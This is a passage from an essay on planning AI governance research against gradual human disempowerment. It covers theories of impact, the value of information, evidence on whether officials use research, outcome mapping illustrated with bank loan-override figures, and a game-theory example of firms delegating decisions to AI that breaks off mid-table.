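Matthijs Maas's 2023 literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, helps identify what the table lacks. Maas sorts research on governing advanced AI into three kinds. Problem-clarifying work studies how the technology may develop, who is likely to deploy it and what stands in the way of governing it. Option-identifying work maps the key actors, the levers each has, and how others could influence whether those actors use them. Prescriptive work sets priorities and makes concrete proposals.

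The actor and power columns correspond to the first two parts of option-identifying work. The reason column is close to what Maas calls pathways, since influencing a minister requires knowing what would persuade her. Kulveit and colleagues describe the problem in detail and then list proposals, mostly skipping the steps in between. A planner could continue from their paper by choosing one proposal and one country and filling in the row.

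Maas found more organised literature on the problem than on concrete proposals. His review is weak evidence about the field today, since it covers a period before the disempowerment paper. He also estimated that it captured at most about 70% of the work on many of the questions, partly because so much goes unpublished. There is still reason to expect the steps between diagnosis and outcome to be less developed because, as Connell and Kubisch point out, they may require moving money, rewriting job descriptions or laying people off.

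### Dafoe's case for building a field

Dafoe doubts that anyone can fill in the table far in advance. His 2020 essay, written when he led the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, sets out a theory of impact for research. According to the essay, people such as chief executives, generals, diplomats or heads of state will eventually make decisions that matter, and research helps by producing assets that improve those decisions. An asset can be a technical solution, a strategic insight, a competent adviser, or the credibility and connections that get the adviser a hearing.

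Dafoe contrasts two views of what a funder gets for its money. On the product model, the value lies in written answers to specific questions. This model suits well-defined problems, such as developing a COVID-19 vaccine. On the field-building model, most of the value lies in the people. Research trains them, gives them authority, brings in new kinds of expertise and connects them to each other. He estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the research product.

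Dafoe concludes that any attempt to write a plan many years ahead by working backwards from a risk to specific actors and actions is almost certain to fail, though trying to write one may still teach people a great deal. His main argument comes from nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard, among others, to see that the world would need to control them. But the attempt at international control in 1945 and 1946 depended on details nobody could have known in 1913, including who would be involved. The most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves nearly stopped it, and in Dafoe's account Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal, distorted it and argued for it badly.

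This argument is strong for distant decisions under circumstances nobody can foresee, but weaker where the decision-maker is already in office. For example, a bank supervisor who will revise her lending rules next spring is a known person with a legal mandate and a deadline, and a researcher who wants to influence her needs an answer by then. The vaccine example suggests that Dafoe would accept this, since he objects to the product model as a general account of research.

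The 80% figure is his own judgement, and he gives no data for it. People who run research centres have some reason to favour field building, just as researchers, he points out, have a reason to promise funders a concrete product. The theory is also hard to test in practice. A centre could train fellows for ten years, place them in good jobs and call this success without knowing whether any of them had improved a decision. It could guard against this by recording each year which decisions its former fellows had worked on and what the fellows had changed. Backward mapping can also help it choose which assets to build. If the decisions that worry it most belong to diplomats, it needs people whom diplomats trust, and publishing another ten machine-learning papers may not earn that trust.

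### Critch's case for health technology

Andrew Critch, who described the production web, went to the opposite extreme and named himself as the actor. He expects something like the production web's closed loop of automated industries to form, and calls the process industrial dehumanisation. Kulveit and colleagues quote his estimate of an "additional 50% chance" that humanity gradually cedes control to artificial general intelligence in a way that leads to extinction. He adds this to a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first such systems, for a total of 85% by 2050. These are personal forecasts, far more pessimistic than most, and the logic of his plan doesn't depend on them.

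Critch explained the plan in 2024. His end condition is that humanity permanently gives priority to industries that serve people and have no use for machines as customers, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. This requires those industries to have enough economic and political weight to defend policies that keep people alive. To have that weight, they must gain enough from AI over the next few years to keep pace with the rest of the economy, so somebody must start good businesses in them. According to his Foresight Institute profile, *Andrew Critch*, he is the chief executive of Encultured AI, which does business as HealthcareAgents. The company gathers a patient's medical records, researches health questions and helps the patient prepare for a doctor's appointment.

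The part of this chain closest to the actor is unusually complete. The actor, the action and the actor's power to take it are all clear, and the reason to act doesn't depend on altruism, since a company that helps its customers can pay for itself. Critch thinks people worried about AI have focused too much on governments and technical research, and that ChatGPT did more to make policymakers notice AI than all the earlier reports combined. He adds that helping patients would be worth doing even if the larger plan failed.

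The gap is in the middle, where Connell and Kubisch would have expected it. Getting from a successful health company to global protection for human-serving industries requires many other companies, a political alliance and governments able to enforce what it wins. One reader asked Critch how people could keep this political influence without economic or military power behind it. He replied that they could not, and that to survive they must, by definition, keep some power over the economy. This is a fair description of the end condition, but it doesn't explain how to reach it. Farmers in rich countries are a somewhat encouraging example, since they have kept large subsidies although few people still farm, but they did so under governments that needed human voters.

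Critch's plan also depends on patients being able to pay. If wages disappeared, health companies would have to rely on income people had from capital or from the government. His chain may therefore need something like the tax on AI revenue, with a legislator as a second actor.

He judges industries by whom they serve, so he could count a hospital run entirely by AI as a success as long as its patients were human. Kulveit and colleagues would worry about the same hospital because it would give society one less reason to need people's labour. A health minister trying to follow both would have to decide whether to protect only the patients' place in the hospital or the nurses' jobs as well, and each choice would require a different law.

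## Asking who would act on a finding

Most people who work on structural AI risks are researchers, and they usually contribute to a causal chain by producing findings. A finding needs an addressee, a person or body that has the power to act on it and would decide differently because of it. Without one, even careful work can go unused. In the 1960s the US government asked Carol Weiss to evaluate one of its anti-poverty programmes, but after she delivered three volumes she heard nothing back.

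A researcher can check for an addressee by asking four questions before starting a study:

1. Who would decide differently?
2. On which decision?
3. By when would they need to know?
4. After which possible result?

A study might test whether lending software turns down good applicants whom a loan officer would have accepted. Its finding could change whether a bank supervisor makes officers review a sample of rejected applications when she revises her lending rules next spring. She would order the review if officers would have approved one rejected applicant in ten, but would drop the idea if they would have approved one in a thousand.

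People tend not to ask whether a finding would change a decision. Suppose a minister has already promised a review, so the supervisor will order it whatever the study finds. The study may still be good science, but it can't change her decision. A researcher could find this out in one meeting by asking her what she would do after each possible result. She may be too polite to admit she would ignore the study, so it also helps to ask what she did with the last one somebody sent her.

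### What a finding is worth

Decision theorists call the formal version of this idea the value of information. It is how much better someone can expect to do by deciding after learning something than by deciding now.

Suppose the review rule would cost £2 million and would avert £10 million of harm if the software is rejecting good applicants. The supervisor puts the probability of that at 0.3. If she decides now, imposing the rule has an expected value of 0.3 × £10 million − £2 million = £1 million. Doing nothing is worth £0, so she should impose the rule.

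Now suppose she could first learn from a perfectly reliable study whether the harm is real. With probability 0.3 it is, and she imposes the rule and gains 10 − 2 = 8. Otherwise she does nothing and gains 0. Her expected value is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, compared with 1 without the study, so the knowledge is worth 2.4 − 1 = 1.4.

All of that 1.4 comes from the reassuring result. The supervisor was going to impose the rule anyway, so proof of harm would not change her decision, but proof of no harm would let her drop the rule and save its cost of 2. A researcher who hoped to be useful by demonstrating the danger would have misjudged this supervisor. Another supervisor might do nothing until somebody proved harm. The study would be worth 2.4 to her, all of it from a finding of harm, although an adviser could have gained her 1 of that 2.4 without the study by persuading her to act on the odds she already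 had.

Real studies are sometimes wrong. If the study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the harm is real, its value falls to 0.64. At 60% it is worth nothing, because the supervisor would adopt the rule whatever the study found. Even a reassuring result would only lower the probability of harm from 0.3 to about 0.22, and the rule is worth adopting at any probability above 0.2.

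To act on a finding, a body also needs the authority to make the rule. A think tank could read the study and accept its findings but still be unable to impose a rule. If the think tank can reach the supervisor before spring, researchers might still work with it as a boundary partner, which is outcome mapping's term for an actor they deal with directly and hope to influence.

The inputs will usually be guesses, but the calculation can still help in choosing what to study. If the harm were 1,000 instead of 10, the rule would be worth imposing at any probability above 0.002, and few studies could push a reasonable person's estimate below that. A supervisor who accepted those figures would gain more from learning whether the rule would work, which has been assumed so far, than from another paper on whether the danger is real.

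### Use-inspired basic research

Asking who would act on a finding doesn't have to mean preferring applied research to basic research. The political scientist Donald Stokes argued in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997) that the two aren't opposites. He classified research by whether it seeks fundamental understanding and whether considerations of use guide it. Niels Bohr studied the atom to understand it, without a use in view, while Thomas Edison developed electric lighting with little interest in the underlying science. Louis Pasteur wanted both understanding and use. He studied fermentation partly to help manufacturers whose products were spoiling, and that work helped found microbiology. Stokes called this use-inspired basic research.

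A study of why loan officers stop checking the software's recommendations could belong in Pasteur's quadrant. It would need a theory of how people come to trust a machine. With a good theory, the supervisor could tell whether more time per case is enough or whether officers also have to form their own view before they see the recommendation. She can be the addressee without knowing any psychology, since she contributes the problem and the researcher chooses the theory.

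But Stokes's categories describe what motivates the researcher. Pasteur had manufacturers waiting for an answer, while a researcher who sincerely wants to protect human influence over the economy may have nobody waiting for one.

### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Even someone waiting for a finding may not use it. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) argue that information influences decisions only if its users find it salient, credible and legitimate enough. Information is salient if it is relevant to a choice they face, credible if they think it meets scientific standards, and legitimate if they think the process behind it was fair and took different interests into account. They draw on cases of water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries.

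Doing well on two of these doesn't make up for failing the third. The Global Biodiversity Assessment was meant mainly for the countries that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, but they had little interest in its scientists' questions and largely ignored it. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries objected that too few of their own scientists were involved. An excellent forecast of total rainfall may be useless to a farmer who needs to know when the rain will start. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) similarly says that in schools, officials care whether a study informs one very specific choice, regardless of how much it explains across a large sample.

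Strengthening one of the three can weaken another. If the bank supervisor helps choose the research questions, the answers are more likely to fit her decision, but the banks may suspect she chose the answers too. The banks may trust the researchers more if they keep her out, but the report may then be about something she has no power to change. Cash and colleagues describe how the US National Assessment of Climate Change dealt with this in stages. Regional groups first helped set the agenda, and a more select group of experts then did the analysis. A lending study could do the same by having banks, borrowers and the supervisor agree on the questions before an independent team looks at the data.

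Since this evidence comes from case studies, it is easy to decide in hindsight that an unused report lacked salience. The criteria are therefore more useful as a checklist at the start of a study. They also cover credibility, which the addressee test leaves out. A study could have the right addressee and still be so weak that the banks' lawyers quickly discredit it.

### What Brazilian mayors did with research

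There is experimental evidence that officials sometimes act on findings. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities to run two experiments covering 2,150 municipalities. Brazilian mayors are close to ideal addressees because voters elect them directly and they have considerable power over local policy.

In the first experiment, 764 officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores in their own municipality. They could then learn what a real study had found by giving up some of their tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. The findings changed their estimates, and larger studies changed them more, though the extra change was smaller than the difference in study size seemed to justify.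 About a quarter of the officials didn't change their estimates.

The second experiment tested whether showing mayors research changed policy. At a 2016 convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors, the researchers randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on tax reminder letters. An instructor presented trials showing that such letters work and handed out a short brief. Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended. Fifteen to 24 months later, surveyors who didn't know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities. Among municipalities whose mayors had not been invited, 32% were sending reminders. Attending the session raised the likelihood of sending them by about 10 percentage points.

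Mayors who chose to attend may have been keener than the rest, so Hjort and colleagues compared everyone invited with everyone not invited, then scaled up the difference to estimate the effect on those who came. The effect across all invited mayors is roughly 4 points. The estimated effect of attending has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points.

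This was nearly the best case for getting research acted on. The letters were cheap and easy to send, they raised money that mayors wanted, and an organisation the mayors trusted hosted the session. The researchers can't rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked as well. Mayors would find it much harder to replace efficient software with slower human staff, and the experiment gives little reason to expect the same response to a finding that supported doing so.

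### Why US cities dropped reforms that worked

A city that tests a reform on its own residents should find the result highly relevant. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos's *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024) follows up all 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran with the Behavioural Insights Team's North American office between 2015 and 2019. The trials tested "nudges", small changes to a letter or email meant to get people to do things such as pay a bill on time or apply to join the police. City staff helped design the trials and had already cleared the political obstacles. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of 15%.

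Two to six years later, cities were using the tested version in only 27% of cases. The strength of the evidence made surprisingly little difference:

| Trials | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| Nudge appeared to do harm | 25% |
| Positive but not statistically significant | 25% |
| Positive and statistically significant | 30% |
| Changed a letter or email the city already sent | 67% (14 of 21) |
| Needed a new letter or email | 12% (6 of 52) |

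The last two rows matter most. Researchers and nudge specialists had predicted a gap of 11 points between them, but the actual gap was 55. If a city already sent a letter, someone only had to keep the new wording, whereas a new letter required someone to decide to send it again and find staff to do it, and usually nobody did. When asked what would help most, city employees ranked priority from decision-makers near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

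The cities with existing letters weren't chosen at random, so some hidden difference could explain part of the gap. But DellaVigna and colleagues found the same gap within cities, and it remained when they controlled for other features of the trials. They also reanalysed the Brazilian data and found a larger effect where municipalities were already sending something, though they caution that another model could explain this.

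The cities had people with the power to act and an obvious decision to make, but most still did nothing. Having someone who can act on a finding is therefore necessary but far from sufficient. The study also suggests that it is better to aim a finding at a decision somebody already makes routinely. If bank inspectors fill in a form at every visit, researchers could propose adding a line for the number of rejected applications a person had read. A new annual audit of human influence might measure more, but somebody would have to keep it going.

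### Making AI research usable by governments

Nobody seems to have followed AI safety findings into government decisions with anything like this rigour. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025) reports on a British workshop about AI systems that remember their users and build continuing relationships with them. Four of the 13 participants came from regulatory bodies, and one of the three sessions was about getting evidence to policymakers.

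The paper recommends engaging policymakers early, coordinating how researchers communicate, and keeping "living" evidence reviews that researchers update as new studies come out. Living reviews make sense for salience, because a three-year study of a chatbot may appear after its maker has replaced it. But these recommendations reflect what 13 people thought would help, and don't show what regulators have used. The 13 disagreed little, and most worked on AI safety or critical theory rather than building AI tools.

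An older case in the paper is more encouraging. When the UK's Competition and Markets Authority investigated the dominance of Apple and Google, it used behavioural experiments to learn how default settings shape people's choices, then based recommendations on the results. Pi and colleagues offer this as an example from digital policy in general, so it isn't evidence about AI safety research. But it suggests that researchers may find it easier to help an authority with an investigation it has already opened.

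### Testing three research projects

In May 2025 Douglas, who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit and colleagues, published a list of projects he hoped others would take up. Three of them are good cases for trying out the addressee test. One would develop indicators of how much influence people have lost. Another would study historical parallels, such as the East India Company's rule in India, Norway's avoidance of the resource curse, and the fairly bloodless decline of the British aristocracy. The third would simulate societies of hundreds of interacting AI agents.

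The list is mostly about research questions, and Douglas expects much of the later work to be building things and pushing for policy change. The answers in this table are therefore suggestions for how someone could narrow each project until it is clear who would act on its findings.

| Project | Who | Decision | By when | Result that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | A bank supervisor | Whether to set a minimum review time for each loan | The spring revision of her rules | Officers catch far fewer planted errors than two years ago |
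| Historical parallels | A finance ministry | Whether a tax on AI revenue should replace income tax or sit beside it | Before it drafts the tax bill | Norway's voters kept control of the state because they went on paying other taxes |
| Simulated societies | A company running thousands of AI agents | Whether the agents may share a memory | Before the next large deployment | False claims spread through the group faster than staff can correct them |

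Indicators, as Douglas describes them, come closest to passing this test. He asks what governments could understand and how people could act sensibly on the numbers, and says this is the project he most wishes he could do himself. He also thinks red tape against disempowerment is basically doomed in the long term but crucial in the short term, so anyone designing an indicator has reason to hurry.

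He notices that the four questions don't cover the possibility that a government itself has an incentive to reduce human influence. If it learned that its officials now overrule software in only 1% of cases, it might conclude that it could do without the officials. It would have the power to act, and the finding would change its decision, but in the wrong direction. So a researcher also has to ask what the addressee wants. A bank that had to report how often its officers overruled the software could also game the measure by telling them to do it more often. Planted errors are harder to game because the officers don't know which cases contain them.

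It is harder to say who would act on studies of historical parallels. A ministry already designing a tax could use a study of Norway, but it is difficult to think of anyone whose next decision depends on how the British aristocracy lost power. Douglas asks for illuminating essays on the lessons of these cases, which is reasonable but needs a justification other than their use in a particular decision.

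A company is better placed than a government to act on findings from simulations, because leading developers say they already run many agents internally. Douglas wants to know how ideas spread among groups of AIs, and whether such groups can escape arrangements that are stable but bad for everyone. A company could use either answer to decide how its agents communicate. To act on the same findings, a minister would have to make the much larger assumption that the simulation also describes a society with people in it. Douglas suspects that much of the useful work for now is figuring out which simulations would be worth running.

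### Research whose users do not exist yet

The addressee test would have rejected work that this subject depends on. In January 2025, no official could have read *Gradual Disempowerment* and immediately made a different decision, but the questions it raised led to Douglas's list. Dafoe's case for field-building as preparation for decisions nobody can foresee is another reason to value work that fails the test.

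Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, also complain that studies of how people use research put too much weight on a rational, linear picture in which one decision-maker starts with a question, searches for evidence, weighs it and applies it. The addressee test assumes a very similar picture.

Their alternative draws on Weiss, who described seven meanings of "using" research in a 1979 article, according to AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*. Later writers often work with a shorter list. *The Evidence Does Not Speak for Itself*, a study of syringe exchange programmes in three US cities, distinguishes instrumental, conceptual and symbolic uses from no use at all. In instrumental use, a finding directly shapes a decision, as when the supervisor orders a review because of the lending study. Conceptual use changes how people understand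 a problem. For example, she might start to think of software that screens applications as part of the decision, and ask about it in every later case. In symbolic use, officials cite research to justify a decision they have already made, or commission a study to delay one.

Weiss thought officials used research more to orient themselves to problems than to find solutions. Carrie Conaway, who has worked throughout her career to bring research and policy closer together, agrees that this conceptual use is probably far more common than instrumental use, which people assume is the norm. If they are right, a funder who paid only for studies with a named decision and a deadline would miss most of the good that research does.

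The value-of-information calculation has the same limitation because it starts from a list of options and possible harms that someone has already written down. In the lending example, the supervisor knew about the review rule and had a probability for the harm. But conceptual work can add an option or a harm that wasn't on her list, and she can't say how much an idea she hasn't had yet would be worth to her.

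This is a good reply, and the test should apply only when researchers claim their work will inform a decision. But the reply can excuse too much, since anyone whose report goes unread can say that it is slowly changing how people think. Weiss also recognised that ideas which spread this loosely can be wrong, and nobody can check them along the way. Researchers on a conceptual project can still answer an easier version of the four questions by naming whose understanding they hope to change and what those people would then notice that they overlook now.

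Researchers can measure whether a paper changes how decision-makers think. *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy*, a study of how policy trials influence decision-makers, points out that it is hard to trace a political decision to a particular piece of research, because so many things affect it, but fairly straightforward to find out what decision-makers think. Before publishing a paper on agenda control, researchers could ask twenty bank regulators to list what might go wrong as lending becomes automated, then ask them again two years later. If none of them mentions the loan applications that officers never see, the paper probably hasn't changed how they think about lending.

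## Outcome mapping: planning for changes in what others do

Researchers who find that a bank supervisor has the power to act can brief her and draft a form for her examiners, but she decides whether anyone uses it. Outcome mapping is a planning method that starts from this limit on their influence. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), which funds research in poorer countries, published it in 2001.

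The centre had struggled to show what its research achieved. In *Outcome Mapping*, Earl, Carden and Smutylo explain that research improves people's lives through "long, busy, discontinuous pathways", which evaluators can rarely trace. They add that an outside agency has most control at the start of a project, when it sets the budget and chooses its partners. If the project goes well, local people take it over, so the agency has least influence when its funders most want it to claim credit.

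Earl and colleagues narrow the usual meaning of an outcome to changes in the behaviour, relationships, activities or actions of the people and organisations a programme works with directly. Suppose a programme installs water filters in villages. An evaluator could count the filters and test the water. Earl and colleagues would ask whether the villagers responsible for the water now check it, change the filters and call in an expert when they need one, because the water won't stay clean otherwise.

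### Control, influence and interest

People who use the method often sort a project's surroundings and activities into three spheres. The sphere of control covers what the project's own staff do. The sphere of influence covers the people they deal with directly and might persuade. The sphere of interest covers everyone further away whose decisions or lives the project ultimately hopes to affect. In the smoke-alarm scheme, fitting alarms falls within the brigade's sphere of control, residents' habits within its sphere of influence, and the number of fire deaths within its sphere of interest.

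The same thing can fall in different spheres for different planners. The supervisor of bank examiners controls the form they fill in, but a university group can only hope to influence it. Earl and colleagues judge a programme by what changes within its sphere of influence, even though its ultimate purpose lies beyond it.

### From a vision to a journal

The full method has 12 steps, starting with a three-day workshop for about 20 people. These are the main ones:

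1. **Vision.** The team describes the world it wants to help bring about. The vision should be more than the programme could achieve alone.
2. **Mission.** The team describes how it will support that vision.
3. **Boundary partners.** The team names the actors in its sphere of influence whose behaviour it hopes to change, usually no more than four or five types. It lists allies whose behaviour it doesn't want to change, such as other funders, separately as strategic partners.
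4. **Outcome challenges.** For each boundary partner, the team describes how that partner would behave if the programme were extremely successful. In *Part of the Team*, a study of a scheme that trained patients for roles in health research, the challenge describes patients who have mastered research skills, bring other patients' ideas to the table and are becoming mentors.
5. **Progress markers.** The team breaks each challenge into smaller changes that someone could observe. It sorts them into what it would expect to see, like to see and love to see.
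6. **Strategies.** The team decides what it will do to encourage those changes.
7. **Monitoring journals.** The team meets every two or three months to record what its partners have done, what it did itself and how well it is working as an organisation.

Outcome mapping relies mainly on progress markers, which have three levels. "Expect to see" markers describe easy early responses, such as coming to a meeting, "like to see" markers describe more active engagement, and "love to see" markers describe a deep change in how the partner behaves. Earl and colleagues advise against setting more than 15 markers for one partner. If partners soon reach the "love to see" markers, the team has set them too low. If a partner makes no progress for a long time, the team has to ask whether its strategy is wrong or the markers no longer fit the situation.

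A strategy can be causal, such as handing over money or a finished report; persuasive, such as running a training course; or supportive, such as providing a mentor who stays in touch for years. Each kind can target the partner or the partner's surroundings, which gives six options, and a team doesn't have to use them all.

The team uses each partner's journal to record who changed, how much, what else might explain the change and what nobody had expected. Earl and colleagues assume that the programme was one influence among many, and they don't treat these notes as proof that it caused any change.

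### ROMA and a test in Zambia

The Overseas Development Institute (ODI), a British think tank, adapted outcome mapping for people who want research to influence policy. Its version, the RAPID Outcome Mapping Approach (ROMA), is named after the institute's Research and Policy in Development programme. Young, Shaxson and colleagues write in *ROMA* that the programme's staff used to look for policy change mainly in official documents. Outcome mapping led them to look for it in the behaviour of the people who write, carry out and evaluate policy.

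ROMA has three parts: diagnosing the problem, developing a strategy, and monitoring and learning. Two of its additions are especially useful for structural risks. One is a "theory of no change", an account of whose interests and powers keep things as they are. The other is force field analysis, in which a team lists the forces for and against a change and scores the strength of each from 1 to 5. The team then scores its own influence over each force on the same scale. The plan may need a different route if the team has little influence over a strong obstacle.

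World Vision, an international aid charity, used parts of ROMA in Zambia to bring what it had learned in local communities into national policy. Its team held focus groups on child health in two communities and chose the goal of making local health services more accountable. The planning tables it then produced mostly concern a different goal, a national policy on orphans and vulnerable children.

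Participants found it hard to say what any particular actor should do. They began with phrases like "improve policy implementation". After coaching, they could write that the minister of youth, sport and child development would propose a bill to parliament. Their markers for an adviser at Britain's aid ministry show the three grades:

- **Expect to see:** the adviser comes to meetings and reads the team's position paper.
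- **Like to see:** the ministry's staff raise the issue with two Zambian ministries.
- **Love to see:** they press those ministries to write the policy.

The force field analysis was more revealing. The team hoped that Zambia's National AIDS Council would help draft the policy. The strongest obstacle, which the team scored 5, was that the council didn't have the final say on policy. The team scored its own influence over that obstacle at 1 and left the space for a response blank. Learning this was useful before spending much money on winning over the council.

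Young and colleagues report that the team couldn't follow the steps in order. It often lacked information it needed, so it had to go back or move on before it fully understood the current step. They report no resulting change in policy, so the case shows that a team can use the method but not that the method works.

### An illustration: counting overrides at US banks

This example uses real banking rules and an imaginary research group. The group wants US bank supervisors to collect figures on how often staff override AI credit decisions, because a falling override rate can be a warning sign that people are losing influence.

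On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies replaced the guidance on model risk that banks had used since 2011. Model risk is the possibility that a bank suffers financially because of decisions based on a model's output. Several features of the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) matter to the group:

- The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.
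- It covers statistical models and some AI, but leaves out generative and agentic AI. An ordinary credit-scoring model is therefore included, while an AI agent that reads applications and decides on them is not.
- It isn't enforceable. The agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.
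- It describes comparing a model's outputs with real results and monitoring its performance over time, but the passages on these don't mention overrides.

The 2011 guidance asked banks to analyse overrides, and treated a high rate as a sign that the model might need rebuilding. The agencies also withdrew a 1997 examination guide on credit-scoring models, which Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists among the rescinded documents. The group is therefore asking for a figure that banks have tracked before, but it worries about too few overrides, whereas supervisors used to worry about too many.

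The group's vision is that loan officers still overrule software when they have good reason to. Its mission is to give supervisors a cheap and reliable way to see whether they do. Its boundary partner is the model-risk unit at one of the agencies, whose staff advise examiners on how banks use models.

Three other sets of actors lie beyond the unit. Banks would have to supply the figures and give their officers time to disagree. Legislators could extend the requirement to lenders that the agencies don't supervise. Borrowers would benefit if officers caught more of the software's mistakes. If the group later worked directly with a few banks, those banks would become boundary partners too.

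The outcome challenge could read: the group intends to see a model-risk unit that treats the loss of independent human judgement as a weakness in how a bank uses its models, measures it routinely and questions banks where it appears. The progress markers might be:

| Expect to see | Like to see | Love to see |
|---|---|---|
| Staff come to a briefing and explain how they look at overrides now | The unit asks three banks to volunteer a year of figures | The unit wins approval to collect figures from all large banks every year |
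| The unit comments on the group's draft definition of an override | Examiners ask about overrides when they review a credit model | Examiners question a bank, unprompted, when overrides and review times fall together |
| The unit names someone to answer the group's questions | The unit proposes a question on overrides for a public consultation on AI | The unit persuades the other two agencies to use the same definition |

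In April 2026, KPMG (2026) reported that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI models, including the generative and agentic models that the guidance leaves out. This consultation is a realistic opportunity because adding one question to a document the agencies already plan to write should be easier than starting a new survey. US cities similarly found it easier to keep a reform when they only had to reword an existing letter.

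The draft definition should also separate cases where an officer approves someone the software rejected from cases where an officer rejects someone it approved, so the group should ask for a count of each. The group also has to decide whether to count an officer who corrects a wrong income figure and runs the software again. If each bank decided this for itself, nobody could compare the results.

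The group's causal strategy could be to write the definition and a one-page reporting form. To persuade the unit, it could run a workshop in which examiners judge sample loans with and without the software's advice. For longer-term support, it could lend the unit a researcher for six months. It could work on the unit's surroundings by publishing results from the volunteer banks. The group can't change the banking rules itself, so it would leave that box empty.

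Suppose that six months later the unit asks three banks for figures. The group would record this in its journal and note that a newspaper had exposed a lender's faulty software the week before. The newspaper story may have influenced the unit more than the group did. If one of the banks also asks the group for help with the form, that unplanned request could give the group a second boundary partner.

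### Does the method pick the wrong partners?

A team using outcome mapping could easily choose the partners who are easiest to reach, because it looks for partners it has a chance of influencing and is supposed to agree the progress markers with them. The groups in the early trials also shared a common cause and had relatively little conflict. The model-risk unit, for example, might enjoy meeting academics and reach every "expect to see" marker within a month, while the senior officials who decide what the agency collects never hear of the project.

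Earl and colleagues give teams some protection against this. They tell the workshop's facilitator to ask whose actions success most depends on, and who could help or hinder the work. They also suggest that a team might monitor partners more closely where the risk of failure is higher. ROMA adds a chart for sorting actors by how far they agree with the team, how much they care and how much power they have. The humanitarian network ALNAP lists this chart as *The Alignment, Interest and Influence Matrix (AIIM)*.

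These tools would show the group that its friends at the agency have little power, but the group could keep meeting them anyway. A stricter rule would help, such as listing the three people most able to block the annual collection and which partner is supposed to persuade each one. If the group can't name a partner for one of them, its progress with the unit may not result in an annual collection.

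### Does the harm go down?

The group could reach all nine markers while loan officers kept approving whatever the software recommended. The agencies would have excellent yearly figures on the decline, but nobody would be stopping it. *A refined method for theory-based evaluation of the societal impacts of research* criticizes outcome mapping more generally for deliberately avoiding higher-level impacts and not accounting for counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened without the project.

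Earl and colleagues accept much of this. They present the method as a supplement to studies that measure conditions such as water quality. They want funders to hold a programme accountable for progress and learning, but not for the final impact. Since many actors produce the impact together, a programme that claims the impact as its own is probably exaggerating. They say the connection between a programme's results and its intended impact then becomes "rational, not empirical".

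That is acceptable for water filters, because engineers already know that a well-maintained filter cleans water. Nobody has comparable knowledge about override figures, and measuring a problem might not help to fix it, even if there is a sensible argument that it will. The group should keep at least one measure from its sphere of interest, such as the number of wrongly rejected applicants that officers at the volunteer banks rescue. If that number didn't improve, the group would know that something beyond the unit had failed. If it did improve, the group would need further evidence to show that its own work had contributed.

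One weakness of the journals is that the team mostly assesses itself. Earl and colleagues reply that in IDRC's experience, programme staff are often harder on themselves than an outside evaluator would be. This may be true when a team uses its journal only to learn, but it is harder to believe when the team's next grant depends on what the journal contains.

### When the decisive actor will not engage

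Some of the people who matter most won't meet the team. Earl and colleagues advise finding someone the team can influence who can influence them. For example, a rural charity may have no access to the finance minister, but it can work with farmers' organisations that lobby his ministry. Those organisations then become the charity's boundary partners.

Young and colleagues give similar advice and add what they call the outside track, which uses public campaigns and media pressure instead of private meetings. A research centre that doesn't want to organise a protest can join a coalition with a group that does. Young and colleagues also suggest a backlash can be a positive sign, because it may mean people with something to lose have started to take the message seriously.

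The indirect route is often the only one available, but it adds a step that can fail, since the minister can ignore the farmers too. If a team counts both friendly replies and angry backlash as progress, it cannot tell when it is failing. The group could avoid this by deciding beforehand what would make it give up on a partner, such as a year in which the unit asked no bank for figures.

A bigger difficulty comes from the idea that a successful programme doesn't try to change its partners in ways they don't want. This makes sense for villagers who want clean water but lack the tools or training to keep it clean. But a bank that saves money by automating loans may understand the group's argument and still not want to slow down. More training or a better mentor won't help, because the bank would need a different incentive. The strategy map has a box for changing rules and incentives, but the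 research group left it empty because it has no power to change them. It would still have to find someone who does.

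## When no actor can afford to act alone

Suppose the research group does find such a person. The chief executive of a large bank reads the override figures, accepts that her loan officers have stopped checking the software, and has the authority to give them twenty minutes for each case. Her finance director then calculates the cost of the extra time and points out that the other banks won't pay it. Although the group reached the right person and convinced her, she leaves things as they are because she can't afford to act alone.

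Asking her to go first anyway would be a single-actor remedy, a measure that one firm or state is asked to take whatever its rivals do. Whether it could work depends on how much she would lose by holding back, and on whether that loss shrinks as other banks join in. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, has a simple model for each case.

### Ten firms decide whether to delegate

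In a simple example, ten firms can each hand a decision to AI. A firm that delegates gains 3, but every firm, including that one, loses 1. For banks, the shared loss might come from having fewer people who can judge a loan when the software fails. A firm's payoff is therefore 3 if it delegates or 0 if it doesn't, minus 1 for each firm that delegates.

| Other firms that delegate | Payoff from holding back | Payoff from delegating |
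|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | −5 | −3 |
| 9 | −9 | −7 |

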